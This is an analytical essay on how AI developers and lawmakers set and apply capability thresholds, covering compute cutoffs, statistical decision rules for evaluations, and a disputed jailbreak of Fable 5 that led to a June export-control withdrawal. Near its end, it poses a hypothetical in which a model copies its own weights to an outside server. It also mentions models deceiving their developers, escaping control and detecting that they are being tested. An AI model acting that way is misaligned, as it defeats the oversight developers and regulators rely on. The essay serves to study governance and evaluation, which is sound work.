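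In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that biology had become a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic said it had applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases, and that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to act.

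OpenAI did the same in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached "High" capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3 Codex as having reached "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the model did not complete the simulated network attack in any of ten attempts.

The cost formula supports acting early. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worth having when a missed danger is more than about 2.3 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, acknowledges that the safeguard classifiers block some harmless work. Vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos, which reduces this problem without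 opening the model to everyone.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 3.4 (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

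Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same conclusion because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 before. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have met it. Without that number, outsiders can follow Anthropic's reasoning but cannot check whether it applied the same standard to each model.

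### A threshold at double speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but it has been no easier to apply than thresholds without one. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI probably doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one year, so if effective computing scale normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

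In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration by a factor of less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

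METR published an estimate in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3, so the cutoff falls in the middle of that range. Outsiders have less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

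The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model had not met the threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

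It makes sense to count forecasts because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had not noticed an acceleration until afterwards. But the company does not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them, and nobody outside the company can test the forecast.

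### Earlier warning levels

Thresholds like CB-2 describe the end of a long process. A developer needs evidence about almost every stage of making a novel weapon to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, but weakness at one stage is enough to conclude that it has not. A company acting in good faith will therefore tend to find that its model is below the threshold, even as the other stages become easier.

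One proposal is to add warning levels below the main threshold, each tied to a measurable bottleneck, such as the time the model saves an expert or how often the expert has to correct it. Reaching a level would require some of the safeguards. If Anthropic had set a warning level of ten working days of expert effort in advance, the graders' estimate of 15 days for Mythos 5.2 would have reached it, but the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 would not. The company would have had less freedom to interpret the result after seeing it. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for automated research.

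Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it most. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert measures only part of the process that leads to harm, so it can go off when the remaining parts are still out of reach. A milder response to alerts reduces the harm from such false alarms.

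### Thresholds from expected harm

Developers also disagree about what a threshold should describe. Anterola and colleagues compared the cybersecurity thresholds in force when they wrote in July 2026. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches "High" when it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model meets the threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category in version 3.0 of its framework. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

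The authors want to translate such wording into a common unit, the extra harm expected in a year. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, the expected harm rises by $400 million to $600 million. The paper then multiplies AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

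One illustrative calculation starts from about $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the added harm from a model at the level of Mythos Preview below $1 billion, its exposure to misuse would have to be limited to about 1.5% of what public access allows. That implies roughly $67 billion in added harm under public access. Using the bottom of the interval still gives about $13 billion, so the added harm would exceed $1 billion even if the starting figure were much too high.

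It is more vulnerable to errors in the other inputs, because the attack volumes, success rates and release factors are the paper's own choices. The paper also compares a year's total harm with a benchmark from American laws that concern a single incident. The approach is more useful for showing what a developer must prove than for setting a number. For example, a company that offers a powerful model only to vetted customers would have to show how many false identities get through its checks and how often users evade its monitoring. The paper proposes no number for biology because it found too little evidence, and for automated research it proposes a cutoff on the rate of progress instead.

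A model reaches their lowest cyber threshold when the 95% lower bound on its rate of completing The Last Ones is above zero, at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. For GPT-5.5, with 2 completions in 10, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. But any single success puts the lower bound above zero, so the rest of the interval doesn't affect whether a model reaches the threshold, and the result depends on how many times the developer runs the test. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the threshold in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

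The proposal would fix the number of runs in advance, which would stop a developer from ending the test as soon as the results look favorable, but the developer could still choose a small number. Requiring the upper bound on the success rate to be below 10% would encourage more runs. The developer would need at least 29 runs without a success, and if it ran only ten, the model would count as dangerous even if it never succeeded.

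## AI rules that depend on compute, capability or risk

A developer can rewrite its own capability thresholds, so legislators who want binding duties have to define which models a law covers. Most have used a compute threshold, a cutoff on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Covered developers are then usually required to assess capability and risk.

| Rule | What decides coverage | Who applies it first | Who can change the cutoff |
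|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer, then the European Commission | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | The state legislature |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same director |
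| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and spending | The developer | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards |

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

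A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the cutoff or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply, and the provider can then only sue in the EU courts.

The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, therefore describes the compute cutoff as sufficient but not necessary.

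The AI Act puts the burden of any doubt on the provider if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and on the Commission otherwise. The presumption of paternity is similar, but a man can rebut it only with another genetic test, while the AI Act doesn't specify what kind of evidence a provider can use. Clean evaluation results are weak support for a provider's case unless it ran many trials.

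The number of operations is uncertain too. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a large general dataset. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Commission guidelines from 2025 let providers estimate the total to within about 30%, so a model estimated at 8.5 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.1 × 10^25. The Act has no decision rule for such cases like the one that protects hemp growers.

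A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details what covered providers should do about capability. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable, be based mainly on capabilities, and include at least one the model has not yet reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories add a safety margin in case testing did not elicit the model's full capabilities or the model improves afterwards. This guard band favours the public, but the Code does not set its width and each company defines its own tiers, so two providers with identical models can reach different conclusions.

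### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that an amendment signed in March gave New York the same compute and revenue cutoffs as California.

Neither law has a rebuttable presumption or gives a regulator the power to designate models. Both laws exclude a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and cover one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, regardless of how dangerous either model is. This makes the trigger predictable and leaves little to dispute in court except the number of operations.

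Developers of any covered model must publish a report on it before release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Revenue roughly indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but it has little to do with how dangerous the developer's models are. A start-up that spent hundreds of millions of investors' dollars on training before earning anything would not need a framework.

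In this framework, a large developer must describe the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them. The laws don't specify the thresholds, the number of trials or the acceptable error, so the developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones, if a developer breaks its framework. This gives developers a reason to word their commitments vaguely. Suppose one company commits to extra safeguards if a model completes 3 of 10 simulated attacks, while another commits to them if the model would "significantly" help attackers. If both models complete four attacks and neither company acts, the attorney general has a simple case against the first company but would have to rely on disputed expert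 testimony against the second.

Both states define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The single-incident limit excludes large losses spread over many small events. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the cutoff.

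Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" frontier-safety statutes that the bill is meant to override.

### The capability test that California dropped

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 used capability as well as compute to define which models it covered. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match the general benchmark performance of a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

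The second test was meant to keep the law from becoming outdated as training methods improved. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed to match a model of 10^26 operations from 2024 is

10^26 / 2^(months / 9)

The compute falls to about 10^25 after 30 months and about 10^24 after five years. A compute cutoff of 10^26 would miss both models, but the capability test would catch them.

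The capability test was also flawed, because developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and general benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a model can help build a weapon. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly replaced the capability test with a cost floor of $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that this change would have made the law's coverage narrow over time instead of widen. The capability test was an alternative to the compute cutoff, so it would have brought in more models over time. The cost floor applied in addition to the cutoff, so fewer models would have met both conditions as computing became cheaper.

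Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models even though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The dropped test would have addressed part of that objection. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for basing AI rules on compute is practical. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and regulators can check it afterwards from records of the chips used. Highly capable models are hard to make without a great deal of compute, which usually costs so much that the cutoff spares universities and small companies. Capability tests lack these advantages because they are only possible once the model exists and their results depend on how hard the tester tries.

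Compute also predicts average performance well. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, show that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Compute predicts particular abilities less well. For example, the arithmetic accuracy of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 training operations, then jumped. A regulator who knows a model's compute can therefore roughly estimate its general performance, but can't tell whether it has acquired a particular dangerous skill.

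*Legal Considerations* objects that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so errors can enter at both steps. The THC limit for hemp has the same weakness. Compute is an especially poor guide for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set a separate cutoff of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general cutoff. California and New York have no separate cutoff for these models, and many of them would fall outside the states' definition of a foundation model anyway, because it requires a broad dataset and general abilities.

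A cutoff also gives developers a reason to stay under it. If a law counts only pre-training, a company can move some of the work to a later stage. For example, a model might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and 1 × 10^25 to generate training data. The first two total 9.5 × 10^25, just under the American cutoff, and all three total 1.05 × 10^26, just over it.

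Even if regulators could count compute perfectly, they would still have to decide whether to raise or lower the cutoff over time. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising the cutoff. But a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a virus, has to lower it, because models need less compute to reach that ability over time. The EU's definition follows the leading models, and the dropped Californian test was tied to a fixed level of danger. State laws with an unchanging cutoff do neither, so each year they will cover more ordinary models and miss more dangerous ones.

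As with a polygraph, the consequence of crossing the cutoff matters. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using the compute cutoff as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Suppose a $2 million evaluation would prevent a $1 billion incident if the model is dangerous. Evaluating every model above the cutoff is worthwhile if more than 1 in 500 of them is dangerous. Banning models on compute alone would be far harder to justify.

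The closer test can't correct a filter's misses, though, because models below the cutoff never reach it. This is a reason to prefer the EU's combination of a low cutoff, a chance to rebut the presumption and a power to add models that fall below the cutoff. The combination is somewhat less predictable, since a developer whose model falls below 10^25 FLOP can't be sure that the Commission won't add it.

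### A classified cutoff

The American government has taken a different approach to the most capable models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and to decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

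Developers can volunteer a model for assessment. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

This is the only rule in the group that measures dangerous capability directly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. There is also good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on them, which would ruin the test.

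That reason justifies keeping the tasks secret, but an agency could still publish the number of attempts, the budget for each one and the threshold success rate. Without these, a developer that disagrees with the result cannot tell whether the test was too short or the threshold too low. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and it has no rule for borderline results or procedure for appeal.

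On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government had finished its AI framework on time but would not release it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

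Whether the framework is voluntary in practice is disputed. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Conner argues that it is not. On 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after the administration approved the release in July. These events fit Conner's argument, but they cannot show what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic's example. If the framework is mandatory in effect, its legal basis is weak. Just Security, a legal website, argues that a real preclearance requirement would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one.

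### The evidence behind the June withdrawal

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It did this by letter, not under the executive order. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

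The letter gave specific legal grounds but few facts. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including Russia and China, and a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology. But it applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

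The technical evidence emerged only through the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made a cyber weapon operable. Rozenshtein notes reports that the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks added that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find.

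If Anthropic's account is right, the demonstration was weak grounds for singling out its models. One successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail or how much an attacker gains. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, removing Fable left attackers with nearly the same help. If Sacks is right about the weapon, a single success could be sufficient grounds, since a serious attacker needs only one. The two accounts differ on what the tester obtained, which an independent laboratory could have checked. The government published no test result and set no score in its letter that would settle the matter.

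The order's legal theory is also doubtful. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order restricted protected information.

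The dispute ended through negotiation before any court ruled, and the government never had to prove its original claim. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce, in a letter dated 26 June, allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the reversal to security commitments by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

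### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a bill that would give such orders a basis in statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

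The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute cutoff and, with small changes, their definition of catastrophic risk. It adds help with cyber weapons to the list of harms. Its second tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would cover a heavily funded start-up that falls below the states' $500 million threshold. Developers in the third tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

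The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This resembles the reasoning in the leaded petrol case, except that it also weighs benefits against the risk. A model with $5 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $1 billion. The bill does not give the outside body a minimum level of safety to apply regardless of benefits.

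The bill lets the official in charge raise the compute cutoff but not lower it. It also requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the cutoff because they make dangerous models possible with less compute. If the official found a dangerous class of models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, they would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a covered model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of any capability score. The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which weakens the word "imminent". A catastrophic risk is already a risk of future harm, so a present risk of a disaster ten years away arguably qualifies.

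A temporary order based on a "preliminary determination" could last up to 45 days. The developer could see the information behind the order and request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, which sounds weaker than the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. A weaker standard is defensible under the cost formula when the harm would be a true catastrophe. But the Secretary's department runs the hearing, and no court can intervene before the final order except on constitutional claims. Anthropic's models were restricted for less than three weeks, so a similar order under the bill could end without a judge considering the evidence.

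A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. Courts could overturn an order as arbitrary under the deferential test they apply to most agency decisions. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment if the department has published relevant test methods. The provision seems to assume that the department will publish such methods, but it discourages publication because a department that publishes none avoids the assessment.

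The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would have barred the June letter if officials had given that reason. But the letter cited military intelligence, and an official who did the same could argue that the limit did not apply. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

### What counts as an incident

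Regulators could use incident reports to learn whether their cutoffs are in the right place. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report any "serious incident", so the duty depends heavily on how the AI Act defines that term. The Act defines it as a malfunction or other incident in an AI system that leads to death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for finished systems such as medical software, where harm to a person is the natural sign of failure.

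It fits general-purpose models less well. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server during an internal test. Staff notice within an hour and delete the copy, and nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Does the developer have to report it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because no listed harm followed | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed | 5 days |
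| New York's RAISE Act | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Only under the same condition | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes | 72 hours |

New York and California also require death or bodily injury before a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, which would bring in many more reports, some of them trivial. A regulator could accept the extra reports, because a false alarm means some paperwork for the developer, while a missed incident can leave a compute cutoff in place after models below it have become dangerous.

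## Applying the legal techniques to an uncertain capability evaluation

Suppose a law requires a developer to restrict access to an AI model if the model can succeed on at least 20% of a defined class of hacking tasks. A tester draws 40 tasks at random from the class, and the model completes 6. Its score is 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for proportions that works well in small samples) from about 7% to 29%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would complete 6 or fewer of the 40 tasks about 29% of the time, so the tester cannot tell from the score alone whether the model is below the cutoff. If the tester instead draws 400 tasks and the model completes 60, the score is still 15%, but the interval shrinks to about 12% to 19%.

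### The same score under six rules

| Rule | 6 of 40 | 60 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with the cutoff | No duty | No duty |
| Hemp: lower end of the interval must reach 20% | No duty | No duty |
| Upper end of the interval must stay below 20% | Duty applies | No duty |
| *Hall*: hear more evidence if the interval reaches 20% | More evidence | No duty |
| Paternity: presume the duty applies if the interval reaches 20% | Duty applies unless the developer rebuts it | No duty |
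| HIPAA: an expert certifies that the risk is very small | Hard to certify | Possible to certify |

Comparing the score directly with the cutoff is the simple acceptance rule from metrology. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, also calls it "shared risk", because an item measured exactly at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. In its worked example, a laboratory may use the rule only if its margin of error is less than a third of the limit. Applied to the 20-point cutoff, that condition would require a margin below about 6.7 points. The margin is about 11 points with 40 tasks and about 3.5 points with 400. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body, explains why simple acceptance cannot be a valid decision rule on its own.

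The *Hall* rule and the upper-end rule both depend on whether the interval reaches 20%, but they have different consequences. *Hall* leads to further inquiry, which protects the prisoner in the IQ cases. Because a duty to restrict a model protects the public, applying *Hall* here would give the regulator the right to present more evidence, such as expert red-teaming results or records of real attacks.

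Under a paternity-style rule, the developer could rebut the presumption only with another test, and a result of 60 successes in 400 tasks would be enough to do so. A HIPAA-style expert who initially considered every success rate equally likely would, after 6 successes in 40 tasks, put the chance that the true rate is 20% or more at about 26%, which is hard to call "very small". After 60 successes in 400, the expert would put that chance below 1%.

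Under the cost formula, a 26% chance justifies the restriction if missing a danger is more than about three times as bad as restricting unnecessarily. The next table shows the errors the three purely numerical rules produce with 40 tasks.

| Rule | Successes that trigger the duty | Chance that a model with a true rate of 10% triggers it | Chance that a model with a true rate of 30% escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
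| Score against cutoff | 8 or more | 4% | 6% |
| Lower end of the interval | 13 or more | under 0.1% | 58% |
| Upper end of the interval | 4 or more | 58% | under 0.1% |

With 400 tasks, every error in the table falls below 0.5%, so the choice of rule matters most when the test is short. But the 400 tasks have to be different. If the tester runs the original 40 ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the data provide about as much information as 73 independent tasks. The interval then reaches about 25%, and the upper-end rule still triggers the duty.

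### Who gains from a vague test

Under the hemp rule, a developer with a dangerous model benefits from a short test. If the model's true rate is 30%, the developer avoids the duty 85% of the time with 10 tasks, 58% with 40, and less than 1% with 400.

The upper-end rule reverses the incentive, giving the developer a reason to run a longer test. A model with a true rate of 15% passes about 13% of the time with 40 tasks, 74% with 400 and 99% with 1,000. The regulator therefore does not need to set a minimum length. The paternity-style rule creates the same incentive if the presumption arises whenever the developer fails to rule out a rate of 20%. If only a high score created the presumption, a short test would help the developer again.

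Under *Hall*, a vague test means that more models need further inquiry, which favours the side with better experts and more information, usually the developer. A vague test also leaves more to the judgement of a HIPAA-style expert, whom the developer would choose and pay.

The simple comparison does not consistently favour either side, but a developer can exploit it by testing repeatedly. A model with a true rate of 25% has about an 18% chance of scoring below the cutoff on one set of 40 tasks, and a 63% chance of scoring below it on at least one of five sets. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before the laboratory measures anything. For an AI evaluation, that agreement would also have to set the number of runs and require the developer to report all of them.

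With a guard band of fixed width, like the British margin for drivers, developers would not benefit from running a less precise test. ILAC gives the example of the World Anti-Doping Agency, which calculates its band from the largest uncertainty it accepts from any laboratory. An AI regulator could similarly require at least 400 tasks and apply the duty to any model that scores 16% or more. This rule would be easier to apply than calculating a separate interval for each test, but the regulator would have to know in advance how many tasks a developer can reasonably run.

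### Known answers

DNA laboratories can check their methods on samples from known people, and technicians can check a breath machine with gas of known alcohol content. AI evaluators can verify whether a model completed a hacking task, but they have no set of models known to have led, or not led, to catastrophes, so they cannot measure how well a 20% success rate on such tasks separates dangerous models from safe ones.

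A capability evaluation, like an IQ test, stands in for a condition that no instrument measures directly. That favours the *Hall* approach of considering other evidence when a score is near the cutoff. However, the judges in Smith's case could consider decades of evidence from school records and daily life, whereas evidence about a new model's real effects arrives only after people start using it.

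Evaluators can validate part of the process with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result cannot be weighed without one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign elicits harmful help from a capable model 90% of the time and records a harmful result from an acceptable model 10% of the time. A clean result is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model. If the second figure is 85%, even five clean results in a row are weaker evidence than that single one, because the campaign usually records a harmful result with either model. The attack success rate that developers usually report does not distinguish these cases.

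Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate on them. A positive control would test the elicitation method much as a gas of known alcohol concentration tests a breath machine. It would not show that the tasks represent real attacks, and it would overstate the method's reliability if the new model detected that it was being tested and the reference model did not.

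### Control of the test

Unlike a driver taking a breath test, an AI developer often runs the test itself, and also chooses the tasks, sets the budget and grades the answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires evaluation without defining its technical content, which leaves much of the definition to providers.

The choice of tasks can affect the result more than the choice of decision rule. Suppose a model completes 10 of 40 tasks, or 25%. If the developer adds 20 harder tasks and the model fails them all, the score falls to 10 of 60, or 17%, although the model is as capable as before. Testing more tasks from the new mix would reduce the uncertainty around the lower score but would not correct for the change in tasks.

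The law would also have to specify whose success with the model counts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that company thresholds often don't specify whether the model is assisting a novice or an expert. A model that scores 15% with a novice's instructions might score 30% with an expert's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the EU's Code of Practice, notes that the Code requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential attackers.

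Outsiders often lack the numbers needed to apply any decision rule. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm-rate result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. A score of "15%" reported without the sample size of 40 could belong to either column of the first table.

### Changing models and unequal mistakes

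A driver's breath result and a model's capability result each describe one moment. The court has to decide only about that moment in the driver's case, but the law would use the capability result to govern months of later use. During those months, a developer can give the model better tools or a larger computing budget without retraining it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organisations building on another company's model may not control, or even know about, its updates.

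A legal result for a model should therefore expire when the conditions behind it change. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to describe, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would fail, and to update their report if one of those conditions occurs or the model's capabilities change materially. This is more useful than a fixed retesting date, though the company is usually the first to know that a condition has occurred.

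The consequences of a mistake also differ. A grower who loses a lawful crop can in principle be compensated, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Errors in death penalty cases are also irreversible, so in this respect those cases are closer to catastrophic misuse than hemp is. But a false alarm about a model can delay medical research or keep a tool from people who defend networks. A regulator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio Kaur uses as an example, should restrict a model if the chance of danger is above about 1%. That chance would be far above 1% with 6 successes in 40 attempts, and below 1% with 60 in 400.

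### Requiring the upper end to clear the cutoff

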